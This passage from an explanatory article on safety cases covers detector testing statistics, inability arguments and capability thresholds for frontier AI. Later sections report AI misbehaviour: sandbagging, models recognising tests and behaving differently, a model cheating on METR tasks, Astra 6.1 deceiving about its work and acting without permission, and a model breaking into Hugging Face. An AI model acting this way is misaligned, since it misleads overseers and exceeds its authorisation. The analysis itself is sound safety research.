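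Some requirements cannot be passed down to the model alone. Whether the detector reports in time depends partly on the processor, so engineers have to test its timing on the installed component, and they may have to replace a model that is too slow for the hardware. Engineers also have to pass information back up to the vehicle team, because they may find failures that nobody foresaw when they analyse a trained model. For example, the delivery vehicle's model might mistake life-size posters for people. The vehicle team would then have to consider what happens when the vehicle brakes hard for a poster on a bus shelter.

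### Why a score per image can mislead

Suppose the detector has five images in which to find a person before the bumper is 8 m away, and one success is enough. The model finds the person in 99% of images. If its misses are independent, the chance that it misses all five is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. If it misses the same people every time, the chance is 1 in 100. R1 allows 1 in 10,000, so a detector that scores 99% could be a million times better than required or a hundred times worse.

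The misses are unlikely to be independent, because the person's coat, posture and lighting hardly change in the quarter of a second it takes to capture five images. Whatever caused the first miss will probably still be present in the fifth image.

A better score can even mean a worse detector:

| Model | Images in which it finds the person | Pattern of misses | Encounters in which it misses all five images |
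|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | Independent | 1 in 10 billion |
| B | 99.9% | The same 1 person in 1,000 every time | 1 in 1,000 |

A team that chose by score would choose model B, which breaches R1 by a factor of ten.

Combining images has the same weakness. Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that takes a majority vote over a series of images to compensate for errors in single ones. If a model is right in 80% of images and its errors are independent, a majority of five is right about 94% of the time. If its errors persist across all five images, the majority is still right only 80% of the time.

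Standard scores also treat dangerous and harmless errors alike. Mean average precision, a common score for object detectors, combines missed objects and false alarms over whole test images, so missing a person 60 m away counts as much as missing one at 8 m. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a 40 mph speed sign. Reading it as 30 is much less serious than reading it as 70, but both count as one error.

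The delivery company could avoid the problem by testing the model and tracker together on recorded approaches and counting those without a timely report. Each recording would run from the moment a person comes into view until the bumper is 8 m away. This takes more work than testing on single images, since 150,000 images from 30,000 approaches provide only 30,000 trials. But the result would apply directly to R1, and the team would no longer have to guess how misses cluster.

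### From missed frames to crashes

Salay and colleagues keep the test on single images, or frames, and build a formal argument from there to the crash rate. They call the template ISCaP. Its top claim sets a limit on the probability that, at a randomly chosen moment, the vehicle is in a crash caused by a perception error. The claim assumes that every other component works as designed. The argument then descends in four steps:

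1. Divide the limit among the hazards that perception errors can cause, and reserve part of it for hazards that nobody has listed. Each hazard pairs a driving scenario with a pattern of errors that would be dangerous in it.
2. For each hazard, multiply three probabilities: that the scenario arises, that the pattern of errors occurs in it, and that a crash follows. A separate claim is that no other perception errors could cause a crash in that scenario.
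3. Divide the second of those probabilities by viewing conditions, such as rain or a crowded street, because a detector's error rate may vary greatly between them.
4. Use a formula to calculate the chance of the whole pattern from the chance of an error in one frame.

For the unlisted hazards, they suggest starting from an American classification of pre-crash situations that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. They note that this assumes automated vehicles crash in the same situations as human drivers, which is doubtful. For example, a camera-based detector might miss a stationary lorry because its side is the colour of the sky, a mistake human drivers rarely make.

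The case study applies the argument to one hazard, a stopped car ahead. The detector is PointPillars, a learned model that finds objects in laser scans, and the test data come from daytime driving in clear summer weather in a small German city. The vehicle drives at up to 40 km/h and takes 10 scans a second.

The first task was to find out how many missed frames cause a crash. For a vehicle that begins its approach at 40 km/h, the shortest dangerous interruption in braking lasts 0.48 s, or 5 frames. The tracker remembers a car until the model has missed it 9 times in a row. The model therefore has to miss the car at least 9 + 5 = 14 times during the approach, which lasts at most 55 frames. If each miss is independent and has probability p, the chance of this is

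Σ C(55, k) pᵏ(1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to 55,

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. Salay and colleagues measured p separately in ordinary scenes and in crowded ones, with more than 10 objects within 40 m:

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the model missed the car ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on p, at 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
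| Chance of at least 14 misses, using that limit | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 485 |
| Upper limit on the share of such scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Weighting the two chances by the shares in the bottom row gives about 1 in 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues assume that the vehicle meets a stopped car every 500 m and that 14 misses always cause a crash. The result is a probability of at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, not counting any other hazard.

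At 36,000 frames an hour, that figure amounts to one crash in about 126 hours, or 5,000 km, of driving. Over a million miles, this would be about 320 crashes from this hazard alone, more than three times the 89 in the sample claim. The true rate may be much lower, because 14 scattered misses are often harmless. But the case study shows that a developer with a seemingly good detector and careful arithmetic can still be far from an acceptable limit.

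Nearly 90% of the calculated risk comes from crowded scenes, although the detector did slightly better in them. The test included only 67 crowded frames, so the upper limit on their miss rate is high. If the same 4.5% miss rate had come from 1,479 frames, the total risk would be less than an eighth as large. The easiest way to improve this safety case would therefore be to test more crowded frames before trying to improve the detector.

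The argument is also very sensitive to the tracker. If the tracker dropped a car after 5 missed frames instead of 9, 10 misses would be enough for a crash. The chance of that in ordinary scenes is about 1 in 300, nearly 300 times higher than before, with no change in the model. Salay and colleagues point out that replacing the model leaves most of their argument intact, because only the frame-level figures need checking again. Replacing the tracker would change the requirement, so the model team needs to know about it.

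The weakest premise is that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues say this suits typical cars, but acknowledge that a model that misses an unusual car once is likely to keep missing it. If 1 stopped car in 1,000 were of a kind the model never recognised, at least 1 approach in 1,000 would contain 14 misses, ten times the calculated figure. Yet the miss rate per frame would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points, which the frame test could easily fail to detect. Salay and colleagues recommend separate formulas for typical and unusual cars. The developer then has to survey real traffic to find out how many unusual cars there are.

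### Allowing for warnings, misuse and wrong labels

Safety standards usually set no failure probability for software, because a program in the same state always gives the same output for the same input. For a learned component, a probability still makes sense, because nobody knows which pictures the camera will take next. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) shows how to adjust a target failure probability for conditions that ordinary testing does not account for. Standards for AI-enabled systems were still missing at the time, and the paper notes that assurance cases were being considered in the work on one of them, ISO/PAS 8800.

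In their invented example, a component looks for stop signs on public roads in Germany. The probability that it misses a sign without giving a warning must be below 0.002, and the developer wants 99.99% confidence in this. With 100,000 test pictures of stop signs, the component may miss fewer than 149. The adjustments then change the highest miss rate that the test may show:

| What the calculation includes | Limit with perfect labels | Limit if 1 label in 1,000 is wrong |
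|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Use outside the intended conditions | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| The same, with warnings of possible misses | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| The same, with a satellite-position check as well | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

The limit first falls because the car may cross into France or meet a redesigned sign. Kläs and colleagues put the chance of this at 0.0005 and assume that the component always fails in these cases. The limit then rises because the component can detect some of its doubtful results. In the example, it gives a warning for 85 of about 200 misses, which supports a detection rate of at least 30% at the chosen confidence. The satellite-position check catches nearly all the trips abroad, which make up half of the unintended use.

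A warning prevents an accident only if the vehicle responds to it, for example by slowing down. The relaxed limit for the model therefore creates a new requirement for another part of the vehicle, and somebody has to add it to the list of the team responsible for that part. The 0.0005 figure is also partly an expert estimate. Kläs and colleagues advise against taking credit for more advanced methods of recognising unfamiliar inputs, because nobody has a representative sample of such inputs.

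Even a small rate of label errors has a large effect. If 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, the test must show fewer than 64 misses instead of fewer than 149. This figure is cautious because it assumes that every wrong label hides a dangerous miss. Habibullah and colleagues' interviewees described not knowing how precise the labels had to be. This calculation helps, because a team that has a target for the component can work out how many label errors to allow.

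Kläs and colleagues assume that a target for the whole safety function already exists and that a fault tree or similar analysis can give the component's share of it. Their safety case includes the claim that the developer derived this share properly, so the side claim is at least explicit. However, the example target applies to individual pictures of signs, and a car approaching a junction takes many pictures of the same sign. The developer would still need to show how often the component misses a sign for long enough that the car fails to stop.

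They also want a separate ALARP argument, because a numerical target can be too easy to meet. If drivers have never had a warning of some minor danger, even a warning that often fails is an improvement, so the target may be lax and a developer could meet it with little effort.

### Measuring the model as people will use it

The miss rate that goes into a fault tree also has to reflect how often each kind of picture occurs in service. Dong and colleagues therefore divide the possible inputs into small regions, estimate the error rate λᵢ in each by testing many slightly altered inputs, and weight it by the probability Opᵢ that an input in service will fall in that region:

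λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ.

They demonstrated the method on an artificial task in which a model classifies points in a square, divided into 62,500 regions. The error rate on the ordinary test set was 1.8%. The plain average over all the regions was 0.30%, and the weighted figure was 0.49%. The weighted figure is higher because the model made most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where points were most common. The weighted figure is the relevant one for a fault tree, and a team that used the plain average would underestimate the error rate by about 40%.

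Photographs are much harder because there are far too many possible regions to test them all. Dong and colleagues test a random sample of regions and estimate how common each kind of picture is from a compressed description of its features. The method depends on seven stated assumptions. One is that the collected data represent real use, which they admit is often false because developers tend to collect similar numbers of examples of every category. They suggest reweighting the data with help from specialists and records from similar products.

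The same experiments show that working on one requirement can damage another. To make models less sensitive to small changes in their input, Dong and colleagues trained them on deliberately altered pictures. This reduced the estimated probability of misclassification for the underwater vehicle, but mean average precision fell from 0.98 to nearly 0.81 for a small ground robot that recognises traffic signs. Dong and colleagues warn that a loss this large can make the model less reliable overall.

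## Requirements for general-purpose AI models: thresholds and test scores in place of safety

A model that reads traffic signs does one task, so its engineers know what counts as a mistake. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, writes programs, translates letters and answers medical questions, and nobody can write an R1 for everything people might ask of it. Developers have mostly chosen a few serious dangers instead and argued that the model is not capable enough to cause them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches such an "inability argument" for frontier models, the industry's term for the most capable ones. The sketch lists capabilities the model must not have and cites evidence that it lacks them. The paper does not claim that such a case would be sufficient or sound.

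Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument for cyber attacks. Bloomfield and colleagues' vehicle templates influenced its structure, and it uses the same substitution step:

| | Pedestrian detector | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Property | It is safe enough for deliveries in this town centre. | It poses no unacceptable cyber risk. |
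| Requirement | It meets R1 and its companion requirements. | It scores below a threshold on a set of hacking tasks. |
| Side claim | Any detector that meets them is safe enough. | Any model that scores below the threshold poses no unacceptable cyber risk. |

Unlike the detector, the model passes by doing badly, so a clumsy prompt or a broken tool may make a dangerous model look safe. Careless testing has the opposite effect in the track tests, where a smear on the lens may make a safe detector look dangerous.

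### From cyber risk to a score

Goemans and colleagues first divide cyber attacks into conventional and novel ones. These categories cover every attack, because an attack either resembles known ones or doesn't. But nobody can write a test for an unimagined attack, so the claim about novel attacks relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and a procedure for taking the model offline. The procedure for taking the model offline is useless once the developer has published the model for anyone to download.

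For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The AI model must not "uplift" this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice or above.

The developer doesn't have to test every risk model. Goemans and colleagues propose testing at least the easiest ones, because an AI model that cannot help with these is unlikely to be dangerous in the others. This assumes that the same tasks are easy for AI models and for people. An AI model that cannot help attack a power station might still write convincing fraudulent emails in thirty languages. The developer therefore has to justify its choice of risk models, and may need help from the government, which keeps some attack methods secret.

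Next, the developer chooses proxy tasks, which testers can run and whose results should predict the dangerous ability. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. One set tests finding weaknesses and another tests exploiting them. To set the threshold, the developer measures how well people of different skill levels do on the same tasks without the model.

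Suppose non-experts with an internet connection solve 10 tasks in a set of 50, and apprentices solve 20. The requirement might then be that a non-expert working with the model solves fewer than 20. The testers also have to choose whether to run the model by itself, let a person supervise it, or give it to volunteers and see how much it helps them.

The three conditions enter at different steps:

| Step | What the developer has to show | Condition |
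|---|---|---|
| Risk models | The list covers the attacks that matter. | Complete |
| Proxy tasks | A model that fails these tasks could not help with a real attack. | Valid |
| Threshold | Help that leaves people below 20 tasks is harmless enough. | Valid |
| Evaluation | Two teams testing the same model would agree on whether it passed. | Well-defined |

Goemans and colleagues don't use these labels, which fit only loosely. For example, the list of test set-ups also has to be complete, because an attacker may build an automated agent around the model instead of chatting with it. Goemans and colleagues also assume some side claims without evidence, including that nothing else can be wrong with the proxy if the tasks and the threshold are adequate.

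For the delivery vehicle, the stopping-distance calculation connects R1 to injuries, but no comparable calculation connects 20 solved exercises to damage at a power station. Goemans and colleagues keep the top claim qualitative for this reason, arguing that a numerical risk limit would suggest a rigour nobody can yet achieve. They also leave others to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

### How hard the testers have to try

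Suppose the non-experts solve 15 tasks with the model as the developer first set it up, and 24 after engineers give it better tools and train it further on hacking examples. The model meets the requirement in the first test and fails it in the second. Elicitation is the testers' term for the effort to bring out a model's full ability. For the most demanding cases, Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving the prompts, tools and training until further work brings little gain. Even then, a hostile government may have better training examples than the testers.

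The score also depends on the number of attempts. If a model solves a task 5% of the time and its attempts are independent, it will solve the task at least once in 20 attempts with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked will keep trying. If a requirement mentions only "the score", testers can choose how many attempts to allow.

A small set of tasks also makes the result less certain. A model that succeeds on 15 of 50 tasks scores 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 44%, so its true success rate on tasks of this kind could be above the 40% threshold. With 30 successes in 100 tasks, the upper end of the interval falls just below 40%.

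One defeater that Goemans and colleagues name is that evaluators may favour tasks the model is bad at, since a low score lets the company release its product. Outside review of the tasks would help. The model might also sandbag, meaning that it deliberately performs below its ability, though in 2024 they considered this very unlikely for the models of the day. They argue that further training on successful examples should reveal some hidden ability, but this can fail if the examples suit the model poorly.

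The worry has since grown. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports a warning from David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. He warned that models could recognise when they are being tested, behave well to get a good score, and act quite differently in real use. His warning doesn't establish how often this happens, but if it does happen, adding more tests of the same kind won't help. A pedestrian detector may also respond differently to a dummy than to a person, but not because it has recognised that it is being tested.

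### Construct validity

Psychologists have long measured qualities they cannot observe directly, such as personality, so they ask whether a test has construct validity. An AI benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, and its construct validity is the degree to which its scores support claims about the ability it is meant to measure.

To support a test's construct validity, its tasks should cover all the important parts of the ability and resemble the situations in which people will use it. Its scores should also correlate strongly with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and weakly with scores on tests of unrelated abilities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these last two ideas to examine 56 AI benchmarks. If a hacking test mostly measured whether a model could follow formatting instructions, its scores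 would correlate with those on a formatting test, and a low score would be weak evidence of poor hacking ability.

The side claim needs more than construct validity. Even if capture-the-flag exercises measured hacking ability perfectly, the requirement would be invalid if the company set its threshold at 45 tasks out of 50, far above what a dangerous model would score.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how researchers build benchmarks for language models. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Then 29 expert reviewers selected 445 articles and answered a standard list of questions about each one. The main results were:

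| Feature | Share of benchmark articles |
|---|---|
| Define what they measure | 78.2% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | Less than 10% |
| Choose tasks only because they were readily available | 12.3% |
| Compare scores using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Compare results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Offer any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Of the articles that gave a definition, 47.8% used a contested one. Benchmarks for alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people intend, often did so because they tried to measure qualities such as "harmlessness". A threshold on a harmlessness score would therefore depend on a disputed definition.

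Bean and colleagues also show that a benchmark built from a convenient source of questions can measure a narrower ability than its label suggests. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics competition. AIME forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to handle. A model that does well on them may still struggle with larger numbers.

The review has limits as evidence about safety cases. It covers published benchmarks from 2018 to 2024, while companies often run private tests for dangerous capabilities. The reviewers' judgements also varied. When two people reviewed the same 46 articles, their agreement was 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The review's figures are still a good reason to ask a developer for evidence of construct validity instead of presuming it.

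### When the score depends on the scoring

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating.

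Suppose a policy required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would need them under two of the three scoring rules. More test runs could not resolve the disagreement, because the rules define success differently.

The right scoring rule depends on the danger being assessed. Suppose a model gets credit for a programming task by finding the file with the answers. This should count as a failure if the test is meant to measure how much honest programming the model can do, but as a sign of ability if the concern is break-ins, especially if the file was supposed to be out of reach. The developer has to choose the rule before seeing the results. Otherwise, it can pick whichever figure falls on the side of 40 it prefers.

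A test can also reject correct work. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, or 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, so at least about 16% of the whole benchmark is faulty.

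OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. This raises scores, while faulty tests lower them, and the two errors may not cancel out. Inflated scores are the bigger concern for a customer choosing a programming assistant, but faulty tests are more dangerous in an inability argument because they can keep a capable model below the threshold.

### Testing uplift on people

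Researchers can measure uplift directly instead of inferring it from a benchmark. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted biology laboratory work with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. Such models had done well on written biology tests, which suggested they might help beginners a great deal.

In the laboratory, 5.2% of the novices with AI models completed the whole sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. Knowing the answer to a written question evidently doesn't give a beginner the manual skill for laboratory work or the ability to work out why a culture has died.

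The trial doesn't rule out that the models helped. Only about four people in one group and five in the other finished, and a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of such a low completion rate. The novices with AI models also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. So the written tests seem to have overstated the practical danger, but it's uncertain by how much.

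This is the less harmful kind of error for a safety case. A developer that relied on the written tests would have added safeguards that the models of mid-2025 may not have needed, much as the delivery company might reject a detector that reports at 7.5 m. The trial is less reassuring about later models, which may be better at guiding someone through a failed experiment. Goemans and colleagues also caution that volunteers in such trials may be less determined than a real attacker.

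### Capability thresholds in company policy

Several AI companies have written thresholds into their safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three such policies, found that all three set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate, and that all three called for evaluations that bring out a model's full capabilities.

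OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, so the company must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could create new routes to severe harm, so it also needs safeguards during development. The company relies on a model's inability to do serious harm until the model reaches a threshold, and then has to argue that the safeguards are good enough. That argument needs further requirements, because "sufficiently minimize" is itself a property.

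OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria, one of which is that it be measurable. This makes sense for a policy built on tests, but it means the list omits dangers that nobody knows how to measure. The 2025 framework put some of these, including long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, in a separate group for research.

A model reaches the Critical level in cyber security if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in multiple "hardened, real-world critical systems" without human help, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs*. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Testers could disagree about how well defended a system must be to count as hardened. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming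 model Astra had reached this level, and it paused some work on the model until it could meet stricter security requirements. It classified Astra as Critical the following month.

Acting on "cannot rule out" is a sensible way to handle a vague threshold. It puts the burden of proof on showing that the model is safe, so weak tests lead to more caution. They would have made release more likely if the company had waited for proof that Astra was dangerous.

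A capability threshold is less useful when the problem is how a model behaves. Later in 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger thezvi, recounts from a *Wall Street Journal* interview that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission. A model can have either fault without being more capable, so a safety case that listed only capabilities could have missed both. OpenAI caught them because it also tested for alignment.

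### What safety engineers would change

Feakins and colleagues argue that frontier safety cases use the name of the method but leave out much of its content. Their main complaint is that these cases usually start from a finished model and treat it as safe because testers could not find anything wrong with it. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one part of the argument for its safety. An AI developer should likewise explain what it did about a danger when it chose the training data, trained the model and released it.

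They also criticise the cyber template. Goemans and colleagues place documents about monitoring and emergency procedures directly under the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, with no argument connecting the two. The reader has to guess why the documents are enough. Adding a side claim that explains this would repair the diagram, but the side claim would also need support.

In older industries, engineers can derive many requirements from laws and standards. Feakins and colleagues consider the lack of an equivalent for frontier AI among the most significant challenges. They suggest industry standards for particular hazards, perhaps similar to the safety integrity levels that other industries use to match the strictness of a safeguard to the size of the risk.

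Feakins and colleagues also want developers to define hazards consistently. Some authors count only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues raise the case of a model that pursues a badly specified goal. It is odd to call this a hazard only when the expected damage reaches a billion dollars. A hazard log, which records each danger and who is dealing with it, would let a team follow the problem while it is still small.

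Thresholds also fit poorly with the ALARP principle. If the limit is 20 tasks, models that score 5 and 19 both pass, and the company has no reason to reduce the risk further, even if it could do so cheaply. Feakins and colleagues recommend ALARP for frontier AI, including for risks so severe that multiplying probability by harm no longer works. ALARP may not work in that extreme case either. If the possible harm is treated as infinite, no cost is grossly disproportionate to preventing it, and the principle would forbid release.

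Goemans and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They wrote that a full safety case for a frontier model did not seem feasible in 2024, and offered their template as one piece of a larger argument. Feakins and colleagues accept that such tests could be important evidence. Their alternative covers two dangers and arranges the safeguards by stage, from development to monitoring after release. It is an illustration built from published research, so it doesn't yet show that a developer could complete such a case for a real model.

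### Safety cases before training

A model can cause harm before it is released. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

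The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should avoid rewarding a model for exploiting flaws in its tasks, and should track whether it recognises tests, with limits that block further progress if exceeded. The proposals also call for developers to repeatedly attack their own isolated test environments to find gaps, keep records that no one can alter, and monitor the model's actions as they happen.

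According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the training run. The managers responsible for the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm within a set time, training should stop automatically.

The rule about alarms is close to a good requirement. Once the company has fixed the time limit, an auditor can trigger an alarm and see whether the run stops in time. "Invest heavily in isolation" would be much harder to check. Even if a company met every guideline, its safety case would still need the side claim that these measures together make the training run safe enough. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the company or by the public.

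OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which followed in November, extends the approach. It says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. During research, when the company is less sure of a model's behaviour, it relies more on isolation and monitoring. This partly provides the continuous argument that Feakins and colleagues want, although the value of each review depends on the quality of the reasons the reviewers demand.

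Those reviewers also have to understand what they are approving. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that a polished safety case no longer proves that anyone understands it, because teams work under time pressure and AI can generate plausible documents. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it, and record what they do not understand. While developing an example for a fictional robotics company, Barrett and colleagues withdrew an inherited warrant for one step of the safety argument. They have designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet tried them.

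Barrett and colleagues also point out that frontier developers do not currently supply safety cases for their models. A company that builds a product on someone else's frontier model would benefit from one, just as the delivery company needs one for a detector it buys.

### The case for a common threshold

Defenders of thresholds can concede many of these faults and still argue that a shared, imperfect limit is better than none. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in November 2026, proposes that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each successive capability threshold. If everyone faces the same thresholds, a cautious company does not lose ground to a reckless one. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI paused training in September without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards,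 and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

They propose perplexity as the main measure, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at each of N positions, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

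A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower perplexity. A company can calculate it during training, without a panel of judges or a set of hacking exercises. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that supporters prefer a shared number to vague promises because it would help people compare companies' commitments and hold the companies to them.

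Perplexity is hard to compare between models that divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models each give a sentence a total probability of 1 in 4,096. If the first company divides the sentence into six tokens, its model's perplexity is 4, because 4⁶ = 4,096. If the second divides it into four, its model's perplexity is 8. The models predict the sentence equally well, but the first appears to be twice as good. To compare scores, the companies would have to agree on the text and on a unit that doesn't depend on how they divide it.

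OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who first proposed the measure, accepts that it is difficult to compare laboratories. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), he also concedes that perplexity does not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable after training without approaching the limit. OpenAI has published its own figures over time, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from the company's internal code.

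Even with an agreed unit, somebody would have to connect perplexity to danger. OpenAI offers a start when it says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. It wants the criteria for crossing the first threshold to focus on how well people can monitor a model. To choose the limit, developers would need to measure how often monitors miss bad behaviour in models of different perplexity, and decide how many misses are too many. International Business Times reports that Pachocki's proposal, when he made it, did not specify the safety milestone that would allow developers to go further, how to measure it, or who would check.
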